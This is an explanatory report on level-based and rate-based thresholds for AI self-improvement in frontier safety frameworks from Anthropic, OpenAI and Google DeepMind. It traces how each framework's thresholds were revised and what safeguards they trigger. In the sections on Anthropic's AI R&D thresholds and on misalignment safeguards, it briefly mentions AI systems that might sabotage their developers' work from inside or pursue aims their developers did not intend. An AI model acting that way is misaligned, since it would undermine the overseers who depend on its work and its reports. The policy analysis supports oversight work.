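# Rate-based and level-based capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

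## What is the difference between a level threshold and a rate threshold?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company links dangerous developments in its AI to the safeguards they require. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. In most frameworks, the company sets thresholds by describing in advance something its AI might come to do and stating what protections should be in place by then. A level threshold concerns what a model can do. A rate threshold concerns how fast AI is improving, and companies use it mainly for AI that does AI research. At a given time, one type of threshold may be crossed while the other is not, so it matters which type a company has written into its framework.

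METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published one that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework, nine of which include capability thresholds. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have taken up the practice too, and both start from capability levels. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and to explain how they judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, which they must define by model capabilities and may supplement with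 other metrics.

### The if-then logic

The frameworks are based on conditional reasoning. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer must delay release or further development if they are not. Its example is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model has this "tripwire" capability, the developer may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

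A tripwire is appealing largely because people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can sign the same commitment. Someone who thinks it will arrive next year expects safeguards soon, while a sceptic expects to do little beyond regular testing. The usual tests, however, are easier than the real task, and a model that fails one may pass with better prompting or more tools. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by acting when a model nears the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it.

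All this depends on a condition that somebody can check. When Anthropic revised its framework in October 2024, one reader objected that the condition now depended on opaque internal judgement rather than the results of specific evaluations. After a correction, the same reader conceded that the older version had not fixed its evaluations in advance either. What a company must do once the condition is met is also somewhat flexible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

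### Level and rate

Let C(t) stand for the capability of a company's best model at time t. The company's AI crosses a level threshold when

C(t) ≥ C\*,

where C\* is the stated ability. How long the AI took to get there does not enter into it. The company's AI crosses a rate threshold when

C′(t) ≥ k × b,

where C′(t) is the slope of the capability curve, b is the baseline rate (the past or expected pace of progress) and k is the stated multiple. Here the height of the curve does not enter.

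A level threshold hardly needs a numerical scale, since a tester can check directly whether the model has the specified capability. A rate threshold needs a scale on which equal distances represent equal amounts of progress, because "twice as fast" has no meaning otherwise. AI progress has no natural unit on which to base such a scale.

One candidate is effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain between two models as the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up computation to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms. For example, using twice the computation with algorithms that need half as much of it gives a fourfold gain. Because these gains multiply, doubling the rate squares the yearly factor. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic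 efficiency each triple in a baseline year, which is a ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. The C in the formula is then the logarithm of effective compute, and its yearly increase doubles from log 9 to log 81.

The other common scales use test results. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. Examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Anthropic's own version (AECI). A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes a change of slope on this scale. METR had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For models released in 2024 and 2025, the doubling time was closer to three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year. That is twice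 the old slope on a logarithmic scale.

### One invented curve

Suppose a company tracks its best model on an index, and the score has long risen 10 points a year (all numbers here are made up). The company sets a rate threshold at 20 points a year and three level thresholds: 120 points, where a model can help a novice make a known weapon; 150, where it can help experts design a new one; and 170, where it can replace the company's own researchers. Just after the reading for year 3, the pace doubles.

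| Year | Score | Gain over the past year | Threshold newly crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | level: known weapons |
| 3 | 130 | 10 | none |
| 4 | 150 | 20 | rate: twice the baseline; level: new weapons |
| 5 | 170 | 20 | level: replaces researchers |

In year 2 the model becomes dangerous in a new way while its score is still rising at a constant rate, so a company with only a rate threshold would have no reason to act. The doubling begins at a score of 130, well below the 170 points at which AI could do the researchers' jobs. A company with only the 170-point level threshold would get no warning for two more years. If the doubling had never come, the score would still have reached 170 in year 7 without triggering the rate threshold.

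In the table, progress doubled at the start of the fourth year, but the 20-point yearly gain could be measured only at the end of that year, when the model had already reached the second weapons level. Measured progress is a lagging indicator of acceleration because it changes only after the acceleration has happened. The same measure can also be a leading indicator, one that changes before a danger arrives, as the 20-point gain did a year before the replacement of researchers.

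According to METR, the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework includes both a leading and a lagging indicator in a single threshold. The leading indicator is a level, a superhuman AI research scientist, and the lagging indicator is a rate, a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. To avoid the delay of a lagging indicator, Anthropic counts a doubling that it forecasts as well as one it observes. Crossing such a threshold does not necessarily mean that disaster is close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for automated research as an "early warning threshold". The reviewers thought it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had crossed it, and agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

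The result also depends heavily on the baseline, b. A gain of 20 points is double a baseline of 10 but only 1.6 times a baseline of 12.5. Companies choose different baselines. OpenAI used the pace of 2024, while Anthropic uses the pace before AI contributed significantly to the research.

### The counterfactual speed-up

People often confuse the rate with a third quantity. The counterfactual speed-up is how much faster progress is than it would be now without AI help, whatever the past trend was. If n(t) is the slope that progress would have today with no help from AI, then

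s(t) = C′(t) / n(t).

The rate compares today's pace with a fixed baseline. The counterfactual speed-up compares it with a version of today that nobody can observe. A little algebra connects them:

C′(t) / b = s(t) × n(t) / b.

The two agree only if n(t) equals b, that is, if progress without AI help would have carried on at the baseline rate.

AI can double what researchers achieve without accelerating progress. Suppose researchers run short of easy ideas, so that their unaided pace on an invented index of progress falls from 10 points a year to 5, while AI doubles what they achieve. Progress stays at 10 points a year, although the counterfactual speed-up, compared with progress without AI, is 2. Anthropic revised its threshold in July 2026 partly to settle this case. It decided that the case would not count, because there can be a strong argument that the trend will continue if other factors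 keep cancelling out AI's contribution.

The reverse happens when progress speeds up for reasons unrelated to AI help. A company might start adding computing power much faster, or find a better way to train. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, relative to a single straight trend from 2023 onward, apparently because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as others. That is enough to double the rate of progress, and a new technique could account for it even if AI had done none of the research.

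The gap between the overall speed-up and the speed-up due to AI can be fairly small in practice. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derived from this a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7. Since the factors multiply, everything else contributes a factor of about 1.2. Even with this small gap, whether a threshold of exactly 2 was met would depend on which speed-up it measured.

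Researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output, is different from both quantities. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better algorithms are only one source of progress, so uplift has to be much larger than the acceleration it produces. In a simple model from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, doubling the overall rate of progress requires roughly four- to ninefold uplift. A survey in which staff report being twice as productive is therefore no evidence that a company's rate of progress has doubled.

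### Why AI research gets a rate

Companies write weapons and hacking thresholds as levels because the harm follows from the ability itself. If a model can talk a novice through making a pathogen, the danger is the same whether the model gained that skill in six months or six years. Some level thresholds contain a ratio. According to METR, Magic, an AI coding company, set one threshold at a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws at least tenfold. This ratio compares an attacker who has the model with one who does not, so it doesn't measure the speed of AI progress.

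AI research is different because the danger is mostly indirect. A model that designs better training methods hurts nobody by doing so. Anthropic gives as its reason for singling out this work that it could accelerate AI progress until all the other threats in the policy "develop very quickly". The arithmetic is simple. At a steady pace, the time left before any level threshold is

(C\* − C) / C′,

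so doubling the slope halves the time, for every threshold at once. In year 3 of the invented curve the company stood 20 points below the new-weapons level. That was two years away at the old pace and one year at the new. If better security takes 18 months to build, the company would have been six months early in one case and is six months late in the other.

A fixed buffer also lasts less time when growth speeds up. Anthropic's first framework called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model and dangerous capabilities. At the ninefold yearly growth in the company's own example, that buffer lasts about ten months. At 81-fold growth, it lasts about five. This argument assumes that safeguards take the same calendar time as before. AI may speed up safety work too, but a company would have to show that it speeds up safety work as much as everything else.

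Acceleration could also compound if AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, which improves the research further. This is called recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic intends its rate threshold to catch the start of it. METR notes that some economic models predict automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months. In that case, the time left would be shorter than the formula gives, because the slope would keep rising.

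A level threshold can also be set for AI research. Amazon sets one at the point where AI could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written both level and rate thresholds. Using both seems sensible because, on the invented curve, AI could have reached the researchers' level in year 7 without its progress ever speeding up.

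A rate can also be useful for planning in other fields. Fox argues in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that policymakers should watch the slope of the curve more than its current point, and that it hardly matters whether a model's true time horizon is 12 or 16 hours if the exponential trend continues. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the trend covers that difference in about six weeks. But a slope cannot establish whether the model a company wants to release next week would help someone build a weapon, so somebody has to test that model.

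## How has Anthropic's rate threshold been defined and redefined?

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The company added one a year later, fearing that AI able to advance AI development might outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. It has since worded the rate in four different ways, three of them in 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions of the policy, and these five introduced or changed the threshold:

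| Version | In force from | Level test | Rate test | Baseline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | automates an entry-level researcher | two years' growth in effective compute in one | average of 2018 to 2024 |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | same, as a separate threshold | same, as a separate threshold | same |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | none | a model "could compress" two years of progress into one | 2018 to 2024 |
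| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | replaces the whole research staff at up to five times the cost | progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | pace expected without significant AI contributions |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | same | same, and further acceleration "seems likely" | that pace and the fastest extended pace before AI contributed significantly |

### October 2024: a level and a rate in one threshold

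In version 2.0, Anthropic combined a level and a rate in a single threshold, and a model could cross it by meeting either one. The level was the ability to do all the work of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher" at the company, which Anthropic would judge by performance on representative tasks. The rate was the ability to "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning growth in effective compute. Under an appendix, the acceleration was dramatic if Anthropic "observed or projected" the effective compute of the world's most capable model to grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

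To put a number on an average year, the company multiplied three yearly gains. Training computation had grown 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and post-training techniques, which developers apply after the main training run, a further threefold:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35.

If effective compute grows 35-fold in an average year, two average years of progress in one year would multiply it by 35² = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The rounding makes little difference, because on a logarithmic scale a 1,000-fold gain still equals 1.94 average years of progress.

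The factor of 3 for post-training improvements is a bigger problem. Anthropic cited published research for the other two factors but called this one an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. A factor of 2 would lower the threshold to about 550, and a factor of 4 would raise it to about 2,200. Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic tracked post-training improvements in six-month periods because it had no metric for their effect, yet they account for nearly a third of the baseline rate on a logarithmic scale.

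By the same arithmetic, algorithms and post-training would have to improve at about 2.7 times their usual pace to double the total pace of progress. AI that does research can improve both, but it doesn't directly supply more chips. If computation keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, the other two gains together have to reach about 290-fold in a year instead of the usual 8.4-fold.

The headline wording of the 2024 threshold was about a model's ability to *cause* acceleration, but the test in the appendix measured only how fast effective compute was growing. A new training method that humans found without AI help could have met the test as easily as automated research could. A rival's model could have met it too, since the test concerned the most capable model in the world.

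In practice, Anthropic applied a simpler check before assessing either half of the threshold. It considered the threshold ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. This is reasonable as a one-way test, because a model that cannot do such tasks is unlikely to be doubling the pace of AI progress. But the check measures a level of capability, so once models could do these tasks, Anthropic would have to measure the rate of progress itself.

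### March 2025: the split

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold into a level, "AI R&D-4", and a rate, "AI R&D-5". It kept the definition of dramatic acceleration and the arithmetic. It removed the level's reference to representative tasks, so the policy no longer indicated how the company would judge the level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), released in May, kept the summary wording of both thresholds.

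The split made sense because the two thresholds describe different dangers. An AI that can do a junior researcher's job, which is the level set by AI R&D-4, may leave the overall pace of progress almost unchanged. Anthropic explained in the changelog entry for version 2.2 that it mainly worried such systems might sabotage its work from the inside. The danger of AI R&D-5, the rate threshold, is that every other threat arrives sooner. Separate thresholds let Anthropic require stricter security for the rate than for the level.

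The level-based threshold, AI R&D-4, was the first of the two to become difficult to assess. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, did not cross it, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, a new version of the policy took effect that did not include AI R&D-4.

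### February 2026: two readings of one sentence

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed in earlier versions to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The new version listed thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, including one for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers".

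Anthropic gave only one working test for this row. It would consider the threshold crossed once it judged that one of its models "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. It dropped the comparison to an entry-level researcher and the figures of 35 and 1,000. It also moved sabotage to a separate row, which depends on how heavily people rely on AI systems and what those systems can access. That row arguably covers the danger behind AI R&D-4 better than the old threshold did, since a model doesn't need to match a junior researcher to do damage. But the policy no longer had a level for research ability itself.

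By Anthropic's own account, the new sentence could have meant either that AI doubles the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities or that it doubles researchers' productivity. A company would reach the second, a twofold researcher uplift, much earlier. If uplift and progress are related by a power law that fits Cotra's estimate (four- to ninefold uplift to double the rate of progress), doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by only about 25% to 40%. Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold under the productivity reading while still being far from it under the progress reading.

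The sentence is also awkward because "could compress" describes an ability of one model, so the test is a level stated in units of a rate. Testers cannot observe that level directly. Progress comes from a whole company, with its staff, chips and several generations of models, so somebody has to estimate how one model would change the pace if everyone used it fully. The version 2.0 test at least described a curve that people could try to plot.

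### April 2026: a doubling with a cause

In April the company chose the first reading. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has two tests, and meeting either is enough.

The first brought back a level-based threshold, much higher than the old one. The company's models must be able to "fully substitute" for all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that could do all their work would count at up to $5 billion a year. Models that could replace only nine in ten researchers would not count at any price. The cost limit rules out a model that matches the staff only in a demonstration too expensive to repeat. It also rules out models that cost ten times as much as the staff, though a company with enough money might find it worthwhile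 to pay that for research that runs around the clock.

The second test is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that likely relate to automation. The company must "observe or expect" aggregate AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of this doubling, so that if the trend continued it "could lead to even greater acceleration". The 2024 wording lacked this condition and applied whatever the cause. "Plausible" is a low bar, and probably the right one for a warning, since a company that waited for proof of the cause would act late.

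A footnote gives the example of a ninefold yearly gain becoming 81-fold, and distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. If computation only triples, as in the baseline year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27 instead of their usual 3. That is three years of algorithmic progress in one, more than researchers would achieve by doubling their output.

Anthropic presents these numbers only as an illustration, so they do not set a new baseline in place of 35. If effective compute grew 100-fold in a year, that would be slightly more than twice the usual pace against a baseline of nine, but only 1.3 times the usual pace against a baseline of 35. No version since February 2026 has given an actual figure for the baseline, so a reader cannot work out from the policy alone how much growth would cross the threshold.

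On its website, Anthropic called this a minor update that did not significantly alter the substance. In the policy's changelog, it also described the revisions as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold. The changelog is more accurate, because Anthropic had brought back a level, added a condition about causes, and replaced a fixed historical baseline with an estimate of what would be happening now without AI.

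The new baseline turned out to matter most. Take n(t), as before, to be the pace that progress would have today with no help from AI. Read literally, version 3.1 asked whether

C′(t) ≥ 2 × n(t),

which is the same as asking whether the counterfactual speed-up has reached 2. A company could meet that condition without its models improving any faster than before, as in the earlier case where AI only made up for a shortage of easy ideas.

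### July 2026: the second baseline

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and no later version appears to have come out by early December. The level test is the same as in April. For the rate, Anthropic now requires a doubling compared with two baselines at once. One is still the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions. The other is the fastest pace of extended progress that it has actually observed without such contributions. If f stands for that record pace, the condition is

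C′(t) ≥ 2 × max(n(t), f).

Suppose that, on an invented index of progress, the company's fastest sustained pace before AI began to help was 10 points a year, and that it would now manage only 5 without AI. A pace of 10 would have met the threshold under version 3.1, but version 3.4 requires 20. The pace without AI can also determine the threshold under version 3.4. If the company had bought enough computing power to manage 12 points a year without AI, progress would have to reach 24.

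A footnote specifies that "extended" progress means at least three model generations, which prevents a single unusually fast generation from setting the baseline. If three successive generations, each taking equally long, improve at 8, 20 and 9 points a year, the extended pace is about 12 points a year and the threshold, at double that pace, is about 25. Using only the fastest generation would put the threshold at 40. A lasting improvement does raise the threshold, however. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as others. If Anthropic treats three generations of them as progress without significant AI contributions, the threshold doubles or triples. If it decides that AI was already contributing significantly by then, the older, slower pace remains the baseline. Anthropic sets no figure for "significant", so the threshold depends heavily on its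 judgement of when AI contributions became significant.

The three-generation rule applies only to the baseline. The doubling needs no minimum duration, and a forecast of it is enough. The original 2024 test also allowed forecasts, with the phrase "observed or projected". Version 3.0 contained no such phrase, and version 3.1 restored it as "observe or expect". That wording mattered in November 2026, when the company determined that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

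In July, Anthropic also began requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could lead" to it. Both July changes make the threshold harder to cross. The level had already risen from an entry-level researcher to the entire research staff. A suspicious reader might conclude that the company was raising the threshold as its models approached it.

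The evidence for that is mixed. The condition about causes is a sensible fix, whether or not it makes the threshold harder to meet. If unaided progress is slowing, the April baseline was easier to meet than the fixed historical one. The July revision also did not keep the company clearly below its threshold for long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the updated threshold among the changes since the previous report, and METR thought it plausible that the company's models of July 15, one week after the revision, had crossed it. Still, the threshold has had four wordings in 21 months, which makes determinations hard to compare. If a model was found to be below AI R&D-5 under version 2.1, we can infer little about whether it would have met the April test.

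### Why steady progress does not count

The July revision specifically addressed progress that is constant or slowing but dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. In the changelog, Anthropic excludes this case because "there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue" while other factors offset AI's contribution. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

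There are good reasons for the exclusion. The time left before models reach a dangerous capability depends on how fast they are actually improving, whatever the rate would have been without AI's help. If a company's models improve at the usual pace, it has as much time as it always had to build safeguards. The rate without AI's help also can't be observed, so a threshold based only on the counterfactual speed-up would rest entirely on an estimate. A company could exceed such a threshold for years while its models improved no faster than before, which would make the warning easy to ignore.

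But steady progress still eventually reaches high capability levels. In the previous section's hypothetical curve, the score was 130 in year 3, with the ability to create new weapons at 150 and the ability to replace the company's researchers at 170. Suppose the score keeps rising 10 points a year, but would now rise only 5 without AI.

| | With AI help | Without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Pace after year 3 | 10 points a year | 5 points a year |
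| New weapons (150) | year 5 | year 7 |
| Replaces researchers (170) | year 7 | year 11 |

AI has brought the first danger forward by two years and the second by four, but version 3.4's rate threshold is never met. Anthropic also has level-based thresholds for weapons, which apply at 150 points regardless of the pace of progress, and a full-substitution test, which applies at 170. Excluding steady progress from the rate threshold is therefore safe only to the extent that the company can tell when a model reaches those levels.

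The company's reason also depends heavily on the offset continuing. Suppose AI's contribution keeps growing, multiplying the unaided pace by 2 in year 4, by 4 in year 5 and by 8 in year 6, while the unaided pace falls from 10 points to 5 in year 4 and 2.5 in year 5, then stays there. Progress is 10 points in each of years 4 and 5, then doubles to 20 in year 6, which meets the rate threshold. By the end of that year the score has reached 170, so the rate threshold and the full-substitution level are both reached in the same reading, and the rate has given no warning. A threshold on the counterfactual speed-up would have been crossed in year 4. These numbers are chosen to illustrate the problem, and real drags on research may not stop so abruptly. But a shortage of computing power can end within a few months, when a new data centre opens.

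The word "expect" allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met before progress doubles, if it foresees the end of the offset. To foresee that, it would have to track AI's contribution separately, and the exclusion makes that measurement look less important than it is. The exclusion is also broader than Anthropic's reason for it supports. The possibility of a strong argument for a continuing trend is a reason to look at each case, but the changelog excludes all cases of steady progress. A narrower rule might have excluded only those where Anthropic could actually make that argument.

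The revised policy has no level between ordinary AI assistance and the replacement of the entire research staff. A model that did nine-tenths of the staff's work while progress stayed on trend would meet neither the level test nor the rate test, although it would almost certainly have crossed AI R&D-4 in 2025. The row on misaligned AI systems would probably apply to it, but that row concerns sabotage, not the pace of research. Anthropic acknowledges in the text of the threshold that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Version 3.0 included the same remark, and as of version 3.4 the company had not added any such thresholds.

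## How do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers set their thresholds?

OpenAI has a threshold between ordinary AI assistance and the replacement of the whole research staff, where Anthropic has none. Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use both levels and rates in their thresholds for AI research. They disagree about how much faster progress has to be to meet a threshold, what to compare it with, and what the company should do once it is met.

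### OpenAI's High threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three categories of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines self-improvement as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

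This text dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on complying with Californian and European law, but said in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The newer document has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement.

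A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research ...", relative to the same researchers' 2024 baseline. This is a level threshold based on researcher uplift, though OpenAI puts no number on the uplift. The fixed baseline matters because researchers who already rely on AI might find each new model only slightly better than the last, while a comparison with 2024 includes all the gains since then.

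A company could reach High while its overall pace of progress barely changed, since researcher uplift produces a much smaller acceleration.

OpenAI treats the High threshold as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then, it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security needed for Critical. Reaching High triggers a modest requirement for security controls that meet the company's High standard. For a model at High in cyberattacks, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse before external release and safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use. It requires neither for self-improvement, which is odd because a company would speed up its research by using the model internally. The gap is partly filled by a general rule that any model at High or Critical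 in any category needs a report on its safeguards against misalignment.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

At Critical, a model is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. The company gives two tests, and meeting either is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which is a level. The lagging indicator is a rate: the model causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". In the notation used earlier, the rate condition is

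C′(t) ≥ 5 × b,

where b is the pace of 2024. The condition must also hold for several months, and the model must be the cause.

A fivefold increase in the rate of progress is very large when progress is measured on a logarithmic scale. If effective compute grew ninefold in a baseline year, as in Anthropic's illustration, five times that rate would mean growth of about 59,000-fold (9⁵) in a year.

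Neither test quite matches OpenAI's definition, which is fully automated research. Progress could run at five times its old pace while people still chose the experiments, so the research would not be fully automated. AI agents could also automate the research without being superhuman, by matching OpenAI's own researchers and replacing all of them. Those agents might still meet the rate test, because a company can run many copies of a model, but only if it also had enough computing power for the experiments. Anthropic's full-substitution test would cover such agents as long as they were not too expensive.

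There is also no step between High and Critical. A company that improved its models at three times the 2024 pace for a year would not meet the rate test, and the speedup would not count toward High, which doesn't depend on pace.

OpenAI's response to a Critical rating is much stronger than its response to a High rating. It promises to halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard, so the halt could be short. The same clause applies to cyberattacks, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and then released a model that it had rated Critical in that category.

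### Where OpenAI places its models

OpenAI publishes its ratings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Its models' self-improvement rating rose from below High to High during the autumn of 2026. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, gave the same rating to GPT-6 Astra, a considerably stronger model.

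The September rating drew on five sets of tasks:

- fixing bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments
- writing fast low-level code for the company's hardware
- speeding up the training of a small language model
- improving an existing model through further training
- solving machine-learning competition problems

OpenAI considers debugging a key skill for speeding up research, because bugs waste computing power and delay results. It also expects debugging to be an early sign of growing research ability, since many debugging tasks involve searching through a lot of information but need no new infrastructure. OpenAI's debugging test contains 41 real bugs that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was below the company's indicative threshold for High.

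These tasks are closer to real research than a general exam would be, but they don't measure a model's impact on every researcher in the company, which is what the High threshold describes. A model that fixes most of the bugs it is given might save each researcher an hour a week or a day a week, depending on how much time they spend on bugs. OpenAI similarly noted that a good result on the small-model training task does not demonstrate an ability to run training at the scale of its largest models. Somebody therefore has to judge how far success on these tasks carries over to the work of a whole laboratory.

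Eleven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had now reached High for AI self-improvement, while its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, had not. OpenAI called Astra the first model at this level that it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI with admitting the result rather than avoiding it. He noted that the company had increased its monitoring and alignment checks, but doubted that these would be enough "if it mattered most".

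OpenAI did not rate Astra Critical in self-improvement. The contents page of the November card lists evaluations for High in that category, followed by "additional informational assessments". It has headings for evaluations of Critical biological and cyber capabilities, but none for Critical self-improvement. This is understandable, because testers cannot measure a rate of progress from a single model, but it leaves readers with little evidence of how close OpenAI is to the fivefold rate.

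### Google DeepMind's rate without a number

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, sets two thresholds for machine-learning research. The company calls both "critical capability levels", but the first is a rate threshold. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" when people have used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result.

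Google DeepMind does not specify a multiple for "substantially", which years count as historical, or whether it means its own progress or the whole industry's. If its models were improving 1.3 times as fast as before, reasonable people could disagree about whether the acceleration was substantial. At three times the old pace, they would probably agree that it was. The vague wording lets the company act on a small acceleration that a fixed multiple would miss, but outsiders cannot hold it to doing so.

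Google DeepMind's threshold also requires that a model has already been used and that progress has already accelerated, whereas a forecast is enough under Anthropic's. Google DeepMind compensates with "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. The company may run its early-warning tests more often, or adjust the alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. This second use of a rate applies to weapons and cyberattacks as well as to AI research. The rate affects how often testers check for a dangerous level, but not the level itself. If models improve twice as fast, a test every six months allows as much progress between tests as a yearly test did before.

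The second threshold, "ML R&D automation level 1", really is level-based. A model reaches it when it could do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" focused on making AI more capable, at a "comparable" total cost. "Any" most naturally means whichever team one chose. If a single team is enough, AI might reach the threshold much sooner, because some teams do more routine work than others. The cost condition is tighter than Anthropic's. For a hypothetical team that costs $10 million a year, AI that did the same work for $40 million would be within Anthropic's factor of five, but that cost is hardly "comparable".

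For these two thresholds, Google DeepMind can use its own progress in accelerating machine-learning research as evidence, alongside test results. It doesn't use this kind of evidence for weapons. When it tests whether a model could help a terrorist, it has to allow for outsiders who might work harder than its own testers to draw out the model's abilities, but it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. This reasoning is sound, because a laboratory that has tried hard to speed up its work with AI has learned something it couldn't learn from a benchmark. The drawback is that the evidence consists largely of internal records. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, called the April update an improvement overall but found that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

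Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+ for weapons and cyberattacks, which is designed to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state attackers. It recommends Level 3 for the acceleration threshold and Level 4 for the automation threshold. Level 3 may add controls that prevent any employee from accessing the model alone, and Level 4 may add isolation of model weights and better-protected data centres. The company reasons that acceleration would come from models built into a laboratory's whole way of working, so stolen weights would be less useful elsewhere. A model that automates research, however, could let any thief with enough computing power reach far more dangerous capabilities in a short time.

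Google DeepMind therefore recommends more security at its rate threshold than at its weapons thresholds, whereas OpenAI asks for the same security standard at High in all three categories. However, Google DeepMind doesn't call for a halt to development. If a model reaches either research threshold, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways, but it explicitly exempts further development from this requirement. It could keep training the next model while working on safeguards for the current one.

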